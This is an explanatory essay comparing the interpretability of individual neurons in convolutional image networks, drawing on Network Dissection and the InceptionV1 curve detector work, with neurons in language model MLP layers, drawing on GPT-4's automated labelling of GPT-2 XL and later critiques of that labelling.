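# Why convolutional vision networks show more interpretable neurons than language model MLPs

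## The question and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these intermediate numbers represent. The most convenient starting point is the neuron, a single entry in the list. If a neuron's value rises only when a photograph contains a dog's head, a researcher can label it and then study the next one.

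Interpreting individual neurons has gone better for image networks than for language models. Much of the image work concerns GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier that later researchers call InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it. The essay *Zoom In* (2020) looked for algorithms in the connections between such a network's neurons. The best-known neurons in InceptionV1 are curve detectors. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, researchers obtained written explanations that predicted a neuron's behaviour well for only a small share of neurons.

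The question in its present form comes from two papers by the AI company Anthropic. In June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Softmax Linear Units* that polysemanticity, the tendency of some neurons to respond to several unrelated things, seemed "especially severe in standard transformer language models". In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues asked in *Toy Models of Superposition* why some models and tasks have many clean neurons "while they're vanishingly rare in others". Both remarks are impressions from researchers who had looked at many neurons, and neither paper runs the same test on an image network and a language model.

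### One channel of a convolutional network

A convolutional network works on grids. Its input is a grid of pixels, and each convolutional layer produces another grid with a list of numbers at every position. A filter is a small block of weights, perhaps three positions wide and three high, with one weight for each number it covers. To compute a single output value, the network lays the filter over a patch of the incoming grid, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. In symbols, the value at position p is

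h(p) = ReLU( b + Σ w(d, c) · a(p + d, c) ),

where the sum runs over the offsets d inside the patch and over the incoming channels c. The network repeats the calculation at the next position with the same weights. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) pictures the process as a small network sliding over the grid of activations.

A three-by-three filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle, +1 down the right and no bias detects vertical edges of one polarity. Over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, the sum is 3. Over a patch of even brightness, it is 0. Over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right, it is −3, which ReLU turns into 0.

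In a convolutional network, "neuron" means an entire channel, which is the map of values that one filter produces across the whole image. A 28-by-28 map holds 784 values but counts as one neuron because the same set of weights produced them all. To measure how strongly the neuron responded to a photograph, a researcher has to reduce the map to one number, such as its largest value.

### One hidden unit of an MLP layer

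Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. This vector, which each layer updates, is called the residual stream. In every block of the network, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token's vector separately.

A hidden unit of that layer takes a weighted sum z of the numbers in the token's vector x, usually with a bias, and passes it through a nonlinear function. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU is a smoothed ReLU that turns 2 into about 1.95, −1 into about −0.16 and −3 into almost 0. The layer then multiplies the result by the unit's output vector and adds the product to the residual stream. The neuron is the single number that comes out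 of GELU, before the multiplication.

An MLP layer uses the same weights at every token, much as a convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position. But the filter receives input directly from neighbouring positions, while an MLP unit receives only one token's vector, into which attention has already mixed context from other tokens.

Many newer models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use a gated function in place of plain GELU. Each unit then has two sets of input weights, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write what it adds to the residual stream under the common variant SwiGLU as

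Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out,

with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), another smoothed ReLU. Here the neuron is the product of the first two terms. Since each can be positive or negative, one neuron has four ways of being active, and they need not mean the same thing. In the last layer of OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron whose output vector pushes the model towards the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens its gate was positive and its other input negative, and the strongest cases had no obvious link to "again". The link appeared when both were negative, on 17.34% of tokens: there the largest activations fell where "again" was a plausible next word. A list of the neuron's highest activations overall would have missed them.

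It matters exactly where a researcher measures activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work tracing a model's computations used the MLP layer's output, after the final multiplication, to represent neurons. Each number in that output combines the activations of many neurons.

### Features, and the neurons that respond to them

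A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a left-facing curve in an image or, in text, a token that refers to a particular famous person. This definition is loose, and in *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues consider stricter ones. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include mixtures like "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people can understand would exclude an unknown chemical regularity that the protein-folding system AlphaFold might have found. They settle on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. The circularity is awkward here because the definition implies that a language model with few interpretable neurons is simply too small, whatever the real cause.

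Most researchers also assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each number in the layer's list. Word vectors, for example, have a male–female direction. A neuron is a direction that runs along one axis.

A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, even when it activates weakly. The standard example for images is a curve detector. For text, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a neuron in the first MLP layer of Llama 3 8B that activates for numbers ending in 8. The test used only the numbers from 0 to 300, so it can't rule out that the neuron also responds to unrelated text, such as French verbs. Another neuron in that layer activates for numbers near 17 or near 170, which one person might label as one feature ("begins with 17") and another as two.

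Polysemantic neurons respond to several features that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A feature's density is the fraction of inputs or positions on which it is present. Features with low density are usually called sparse. Dog heads and references to Martin Luther King are both sparse features, because most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most tokens in a body of text don't refer to King.

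A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. This interference does little harm when the features are sparse and seldom occur together. An image layer in superposition might store "cat face" and "car front" as two blends of the same few channels, so that each of those channels responds to both. In a language model, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer of 512 MLP neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active items from a larger learned dictionary. One run gave 4,096 features, eight for every neuron, though the researchers leave open whether the model is really composed of such features.

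Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a model that has a single on-off neuron. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the correct token for A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives the lower loss. Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes of architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic, because language models train on cross-entropy loss. Image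 classifiers usually do too, so this argument alone is no reason to expect a difference between the two.

### What the nonlinearity does to the axes

In a purely linear part of a network, there is no reason for a feature to line up with a neuron. One can multiply a word vector by any invertible matrix, put the inverse matrix into the next layer's weights, and get a model with identical outputs whose individual coordinates mean something different.

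ReLU removes that freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, suppose a layer with two neurons carries two features with nonnegative strengths a and b. If each feature has its own axis, the activations are (a, b) and ReLU changes nothing. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The input a = 0, b = 1 then gives (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU cuts to (0.71, 0). The input a = b = 0.5 also gives (0.71, 0). The next layer receives the same activations for both inputs, so training will tend to push the features back towards the axes.

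Axes that the architecture makes special in this way form a privileged basis. The channels of a convolutional network just after ReLU and the hidden units of a language model's MLP layer just after GELU both have one. The architecture doesn't give the residual stream a privileged basis, though training seems to produce a weak one. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched individual residual-stream coordinates between pairs of language models and found an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation.

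Experiments in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) support the link between activation function and axes. They used new activation functions that favour a different set of directions, and after training the activations clustered only around those directions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows theoretically that if two networks represent the same information up to a linear map, the task is hard enough, and the networks make real use of their nonlinearities, then their individual axes must match as well. Matching axes are not necessarily interpretable, however, because two networks could both have a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts.

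The nonlinearity encourages features to align with individual neurons, but other pressures can outweigh this incentive, and training can also remove it. When Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network a bias on its hidden layer and trained it only to reproduce its input, the biases became positive and kept the neurons in the range where ReLU has no effect. When the network couldn't bypass ReLU this way, the outcome depended on how often features were present. In networks with five ReLU neurons trained on ten features, every neuron represented a single feature when each feature was present at least half the time. With the same activation function, all five neurons were polysemantic when each feature was present 5% to 8% of the time.

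The MLP architecture does not rule out clean neurons either. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs on regression problems with clustered data, and a substantial fraction of the neurons came to activate mainly on inputs from a single cluster.

### Four explanations for a gap of uncertain size

Researchers have four candidate explanations for the difference between image networks and language models. The data explanation is that language has more features, each of them rarer, so it is more efficient to pack several into one neuron. The convolution explanation is that a filter reused across an image must detect a local pattern that is useful everywhere, which favours simple, nameable channels. The layer design explanation is that transformer MLPs, with their particular activation functions, encourage features to align with individual neurons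 less than the layers of image networks do. The measurement explanation is that researchers tested the two kinds of neuron differently, and the test for language was harder to pass.

The proposed explanations could all be partly right, and it isn't clear how large the difference in interpretability is. In a blinded test in *Softmax Linear Units*, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 35% of the neurons in ordinary transformers. That is hard to reconcile with much the same team's description, three months later, of interpretable neurons as "vanishingly rare" in some models. Arora and colleagues find that circuits built from neurons in Llama 3.1 8B can be as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. The evidence from vision models is also disputed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet,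 an older convolutional network, people found the main directions of variation significantly easier to interpret than the neurons.

No study has yet run the same test on an image network and a language model that are otherwise matched. The closest is de Varda and colleagues' comparison of their language model results with earlier work on convolutional networks. With the same matching method, the image networks' own axes came much closer to the best possible alignment than the language models' did. This supports a real gap, but the language model results come from the residual stream, which has no neurons in the sense used here.

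## What was catalogued in image networks

Neurons in image networks are considered interpretable largely because of two bodies of work. In one, researchers ran the same automatic test on every unit (here, a channel) in a layer. This can show how common interpretable units are, at least by the standard of the test. In the other, researchers spent months studying a few units they had selected. Close study can establish that a unit detects curves, for example, and how it does so, but a few selected units can't be used to estimate how many others are interpretable.

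### An automatic test for every unit

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) provides the most systematic count. It treats each unit as if it were a program for outlining one kind of thing in an image. The study merged five annotated image collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

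For each unit k, the test goes as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's map of activations.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where the activation reaches T. For an image x, this active region is M(x).
4. For each concept c, compare the active region with L(x), the region labelled as c, by computing their intersection over union:

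   IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The sums run over the images that have at least one label of the same category as c. The unit gets the concept with the highest score, and it counts as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04.

The pass mark is lenient. Suppose a unit's active region covers 5,000 pixels and cars cover 20,000. If 1,000 pixels belong to both, the union is 24,000 pixels and the score is about 0.042. The unit passes as a car detector although four fifths of its active region lies outside cars. But an active region scattered at random would score 0.005 at most, and the 0.5% threshold keeps even excellent units from scoring very high. If all 5,000 active pixels lay on cars, the score would be only 0.25. Among the units the group selected for a poster published by MIT CSAIL, one in VGG-16 scores 0.205 and another 0.058. Changing the pass mark changes how many units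 pass, but Bau and colleagues found that it doesn't change the ranking of the networks.

Broden's vocabulary is another limit. A unit that detects something recognisable will not be counted as interpretable if Broden has no label for it. The merged labels also drop distinctions in position, such as "left" and "top".

Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement, using AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw the 15 image patches that activated a unit most strongly and decided whether a phrase described most of them. They agreed with a phrase written by another person for 59% of units in the first convolutional layer, 49% in the second, 64% in the third, 67% in the fourth and 76% in the fifth and last. Among those units, they accepted the automatic label 37% of the time in the first layer and 71% in the last.

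### How many units passed

MIT CSAIL published the automatic results for each unit. The table gives the counts for several versions of AlexNet. The second-to-last column counts each concept once, even if several units share it.

| Training | Layer | Units that passed | Share | Distinct concepts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (Places) | 5 | 99 of 256 | 39% | 61 | MIT CSAIL |
| Scenes (Places) | 3 | 101 of 384 | 26% | 38 | MIT CSAIL |
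| Objects and scenes (ImageNet and Places) | 3 | 110 of 384 | 29% | 40 | MIT CSAIL |
| Objects (ImageNet) | 1 | 13 of 96 | 14% | 7 | MIT CSAIL |
| Predicting sound from video frames | 5 | 48 of 256 | 19% | 21 | MIT CSAIL |
| Predicting the camera's own motion | 5 | 37 of 256 | 14% | 13 | MIT CSAIL |
| Stopped early in training | 5 | 88 of 256 | 34% | 29 | MIT CSAIL |
| Stopped after about 1,100 steps | 4 | 166 of 384 | 43% | 20 | MIT CSAIL |

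The share of units that pass is highest in a network that has learned almost nothing. Its top-scoring units are all labelled "grass", probably because a lawn is a large, uniform texture that even a crude filter can detect. This is a good reason to distrust that share as a measure of interpretability, and Bau and colleagues count distinct concepts instead. That count rises in the last layer from 29 early in training to about 60.

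The 39% for the last layer is also only about half of the 76% that raters found interpretable in the same layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. Raters saw only the patches that activated a unit most and could describe them with any phrase, while the automatic test scored the unit over the whole image set with a fixed vocabulary. Anyone comparing image units with language neurons has to decide which figure to use.

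Units detect different things in different layers. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same project, groups the units that raters found interpretable by type of label. In the first layer, 36 of the 57 interpretable units had colour labels and 19 had texture labels. In the last layer, 114 of the 194 had object labels and only 12 had colour labels.

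Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several networks and found the most distinct concepts in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG had the most relative to the number of units in the layer. Training on scenes produced more distinct concepts than training on single objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising the many objects in it. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as predicting sound, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

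When Bau and colleagues widened the last layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, they found many more concepts, at nearly the same accuracy. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. They suggest that AlexNet may have reached the limit of what it can separate, or that only a limited number of concepts may be useful to separate for scene recognition.

### Rotating the axes

These counts would mean little if every direction in activation space looked as interpretable as a single unit. Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units seemed as meaningful as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes.

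Network Dissection applied a random rotation Q to the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5 layer, making each new unit a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation by applying the transpose of Q, so the network's output need not change, but the number of distinct concepts that individual units detected fell by 80%.

Bau and colleagues applied fractional powers of the rotation Q, from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), and the number of concepts fell as the power rose. For a first layer with 96 channels, MIT CSAIL's published results list six concepts at a power of 0.2 and four at 0.6.

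Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two further AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count dropped in both. To check that a network could learn from rotated activations, they froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier and retrained the layers above from scratch, with and without a rotation in between. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the rotated activations were about as useful to the network, though far harder for people to label.

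The result fits the privileged-basis account, but it is weaker evidence that each unit responds to only one thing. A random rotation mixes every channel with every other, so it is a weak baseline, and a unit can be more interpretable than the rotated directions while responding to two or three unrelated things. Some carefully chosen set of directions might still be more interpretable than the units.

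Training methods also affect alignment. Four AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, significantly reduced the number, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. Most of the hand analysis of image neurons was done on the original InceptionV1, which predates batch normalisation and so may be a favourable case.

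### Ten curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the most intensive study of single image neurons. It examines ten units in layer 3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves of a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments that these units detect curves, four based on the units' behaviour and three on the weights.

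The researchers began with feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise a unit's activation. For these units it always produced curves, even when the researchers rewarded it for producing varied images. Every mark in such an image is there to raise the activation, so the method shows that curves cause the response, which photographs that merely happen to contain curves could not show.

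They then looked at real photographs. For one unit, 3b:379, Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 images, sampled evenly from weak to strong activations, without seeing how strongly each image activated the unit. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and images with no curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. The unit is active in only 11% of cases, and then usually weakly, so the researchers also weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activation.

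The other 45% is the weakest point in the case. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualised what had activated the unit in the doubtful images, many of the visualisations showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. Their explanation is plausible, but the method draws whatever the units in the previous layer contributed, and several of those units are themselves curve and line detectors, so it may be biased towards showing curves.

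To control the stimuli more closely, the researchers rendered curves of every orientation and many radii. The best of these raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Activation depended heavily on orientation and much less on radius. A straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, produced a partial response within a narrow band of orientations. Sharp angles produced weaker responses than rounded ones, and colour and brightness made little difference. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

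The fourth argument considers the ten units together. When an image that activates one curve detector is slowly rotated, that unit's activation falls along a bell-shaped curve while the next unit's rises. Together the ten cover most of the circle of orientations, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other units that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors in such gaps that had not been visible in individual neurons.

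The remaining arguments come from the circuit, meaning the weights that connect these units to the layers before and after. InceptionV1 builds up to curves in stages: edge detectors feed line detectors and small curve detectors, which in turn feed the ten units in 3b. The link between an early curve detector and a later one is a five-by-five grid of weights. When both prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace out the curve itself, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later unit thus adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The other units in the family have much the same pattern, rotated. (The grid is a slight simplification, since it multiplies together two successive sets of weights and ignores the ReLU between them.)

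In later layers, curve detectors feed into the units one would expect, such as detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a replacement circuit by hand, setting the weights according to their theory of how curve detection works rather than copying the trained values. The artificial units approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, although they handle colour and texture less well. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, so a wrong theory would be unlikely to reproduce its behaviour.

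InceptionV1 has curve units in four consecutive layers, and those outside layer 3b respond less cleanly. In the two layers before 3b, curve detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. In the layer after 3b, one unit detects the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, though it first seemed to detect upward curves, with some confusing extra responses.

*Zoom In* concedes that the seven arguments don't rule out a rare second stimulus. They do establish that these units respond mainly to curves, with more evidence than researchers have for almost any other neuron. But the ten units make up less than 1% of the channels in the network's first five layers. *Zoom In* also makes the much broader claim that the typical neuron (or sometimes another direction) is understandable. It bases this on the researchers' experience over thousands of hours and gives no count of understandable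 neurons.

### Families in the early layers

Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI catalogued all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, which is the nearest thing to a count for that network. The catalogue covers about a tenth of the network, which has around 10,000 neurons according to Distill, the online journal that published the work. The researchers sorted the units into families, sets of units in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. To do this, they used feature visualisations, photographs that activated each unit, and the weights to neighbouring layers.

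According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter review of the catalogue, two simple families make up 85% of the filters in the first layer. One detects edges or lines at different orientations, and the other detects contrasts between colours. By the third layer there are detectors for longer lines, corners and tiny curves. The fourth layer has detectors for small circles, triangles and an absence of colour. The fifth has more than a dozen families, including detectors for boundaries between objects, parting fur and crude heads.

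Some of the families were unexpected. *Zoom In* describes high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These confused the researchers at first, but the units seem to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. All seven arguments used for curve detectors can be adapted to them.

The catalogue is exhaustive, but its standard for a successful explanation is loose. Some units have their own article, while the researchers spent only a few minutes on many others. They set no minimum score for placing a unit in a family, and they describe many of the families as categories of convenience. They also found many fifth-layer units hard to describe, such as those that respond partly to some animal's body but also to much else. The 85% and Network Dissection's 39% measure different things, so they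 can't be compared directly.

The two methods sometimes disagree about the same unit. Many fifth-layer units that look like curve, boundary or eye detectors correlate only weakly with any Broden concept, and their best match is often an object that such an early layer could hardly detect. One unit matches "cat" best but appears to detect whiskers pointing left. In such cases, the automatic test understates how interpretable the unit is.

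### Units with several meanings

The test can also err in the other direction. Bau and colleagues allow that a unit may detect several concepts, but they keep only the highest-scoring one. In a scene-trained GoogLeNet, unit 759 of layer 4e responds to white ellipsoids and to jet aircraft. MIT CSAIL gives it a score of 0.144, more than three times the pass mark. Another unit in the layer responds to both horses and dogs. Bau and colleagues regard both units as generalising a concept. This is easy to accept for two four-legged animals, but for ellipsoids and jets it depends on how much weight one gives to a smooth white shape.

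Unit 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cats' legs and car fronts, is a clearer example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Feature visualisation produces separate images of whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than of a shared feature such as headlights that look like eyes, and *Zoom In* concludes that the unit isn't responding to anything they have in common. *Feature Visualization*, an earlier survey of the same network's units from 2017, reported neurons that react to unrelated concepts from layer 4d onwards, well beyond the five layers covered by the later catalogue.

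Neurons with several meanings make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

*Zoom In* also traces how one of these mixtures arises. Layer 4c contains a unit that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its window with car windows at the top, so the network can tell cars from dogs. But the next layer has no single car detector. Instead, the weights spread the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. *Zoom In* attributes this to superposition, which does little harm here because cars and dogs seldom appear together.

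So even the best-studied image network mixes features that it has already separated. Later work has begun to separate them again using sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that these can split some polysemantic units in the early layers into cleaner features, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) cites similar success in layer 5b, near the network's output.

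## What was measured in GPT-2 and other language models

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a label for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then measured how well each label predicted its neuron's activations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. About 0.3% of the labels scored at least 0.8, and this share is the most quoted figure for language models.

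These studies date from 2020 to 2023, and later work has revised their findings. Newer automatic labels score much higher, and in 2026 researchers traced a model's computations through individual neurons more successfully than one would expect from the early figures.

### How GPT-4 labelled and scored a neuron

Network Dissection picks each unit's label from a fixed list of concepts, whereas GPT-4 could write any short phrase. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

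1. Run 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's training data, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Find the five excerpts that contain the neuron's highest activations. Set negative activations to zero, convert the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and show GPT-4 each token beside its number. GPT-4 writes a label, such as "days of the week".
3. Give GPT-4 the label and some new excerpts, this time without the activations. GPT-4 predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
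4. Compare the predicted activations with the real ones.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the simulated activation for each token is the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that GPT-4 gives to each.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the two series:

score = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (aᵢ − ā)² ).

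Here aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated activation, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. A label can score high while missing much of a neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The prediction misses the second response, but the score is 56/64, or 0.875.

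The score depends heavily on which excerpts are used for the last two steps. Bills and colleagues used two versions, one with five random excerpts and one that adds five excerpts on which the neuron is highly active. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in the course notes *Automated Interpretability* that the second version is used because most neurons are active so rarely that a few random excerpts may contain no response to predict. However, the added excerpts bias the score towards each neuron's strongest responses. OpenAI, where the team worked, therefore describes a score of 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

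A high correlation need not mean that the label captures what matters to GPT-2. To check this, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions of the next token changed. Their formula was

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean),

where D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. D(simulated) compares GPT-2's original predictions with those it makes using the simulated activations. D(mean) does the same with the neuron held at its average value. A score of 1 means that the simulation leaves GPT-2's predictions intact, and 0 means that it does no better than the constant. This test is expensive to run. The team found that correlation was a reasonable stand-in, and used it for most of the results.

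### The scores in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number at about 1,700, or about 0.6%.

Another common figure is that GPT-4's labels account for more than half of the variance in the activations of 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. This corresponds to a score above about 0.71, not 0.5, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation. Consistent with this, Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 is better than roughly 98.5% of the neurons. More than 1.7% of neurons must therefore score above 0.5.

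*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 0.15, which is still very low and corresponds to about 2% of the variance. Scores fall with depth, and Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 best-explained neurons were in the early layers. Scores also fall as the model under study gets larger, and OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain.

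The low scores were partly due to GPT-4. Contractors in the same study wrote labels that scored higher than GPT-4's, but Pichat and colleagues note that the human labels also scored low. GPT-4 was also worse than people at predicting activations from a label, so the simulation could lower even a good label's score. Changing the format of the excerpts shown to GPT-4 made little difference. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler formats, using GPT-3.5 to simulate the activations, and GPT-4's labels for random neurons averaged between 0.119 and 0.124, compared with 0.121 for the original format.

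Another experiment by Bills and colleagues shows that the neurons themselves also contributed to the low scores. In layer 10, they started from random directions in activation space instead of neurons. GPT-4 labelled each direction and simulated its activations, then the researchers adjusted the direction to bring its real activations closer to the simulated ones and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. Both averages came from the same labeller, simulator and test. Network Dissection compared image units only with random directions, whereas this experiment compared neurons with directions chosen to be easy to explain. However, the researchers optimised the directions for the same score they reported, and the experiment does not show how many such directions there are or whether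 GPT-2 uses them.

People can rate labels much more favourably than the correlation scores suggest. Five of the researchers on Lee and colleagues' paper rated labels from 1 to 5 while looking at a display of the neuron's activations. For neurons that had originally scored above 0.35, they gave GPT-4's labels an average of 4.37. Labels produced in the same way for neurons above the same cut-off averaged only 0.23 in the simulation test. The raters weren't independent and the GPT-3.5 simulator was weaker than the original one, but the gap is large enough to make it risky to treat a low score as proof that a neuron has no recognisable meaning. The 35% from the blinded test in *Softmax Linear Units* is another reason for caution.

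A high score also doesn't prove that a neuron has only one meaning. Zhang and Wang point out that a label can list several things, so if GPT-4 names all five unrelated things that a neuron responds to, the label can score as well as an accurate label for a neuron that responds to only one. Broad labels also score well. For example, "stop" can score highly for a neuron that responds only to "don't stop" or "can't stop".

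OpenAI acknowledges that most of the well-explained neurons are "not very interesting". The ones the team singled out tend to depend on context. Pichat and colleagues list several, including a neuron for "had" in hypothetical statements, one for "together" after "get", and one that activates when a sequence such as 1, 2, 3 breaks its pattern. Another activates wherever "from" is a likely next word, whatever the current word is. Someone looking for what the words that activate it have in common would probably miss this.

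Later scores are much higher. Choi and colleagues report an average of 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their test used 20 highly active excerpts for every five random ones, so this average isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

### Errors in the best labels

Huang and colleagues tested whether the top-scoring labels were true. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8, and treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the label covers and nothing else.

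To test the first half of the claim, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and write a sentence around each. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the passages fitted the label. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the strings that its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the strings that activated the neuron. The F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, the score was zero, so the labels carry information.

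This is a strict test, because it counts any activation above zero as a response, however weak. The label "days of the week" would score badly for a neuron that responds strongly to weekdays and faintly to many other words, even though it might fairly summarize what the neuron contributes. But the original score did not predict which labels in this top group would do well on the test, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1.

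Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a high score. For example, a neuron might activate only on "2000" but have the label "years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about half of what it covers. The original test would reveal the error only if "2001" appeared in one of the excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that it appears among the five random ones is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score.

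Some of the errors come from the wording of the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and often failed to activate on a weekday without "on" before it. A better label might have described a kind of phrase. Another neuron, which GPT-4 had labelled as responding to small or minor changes, activated about as strongly on words like "enormous" and "momentous", so it may respond to the size of a change. The researchers inspected 100 labels that failed to cover some of their neuron's responses, and at least six of these left out the opposite of the concept they named.

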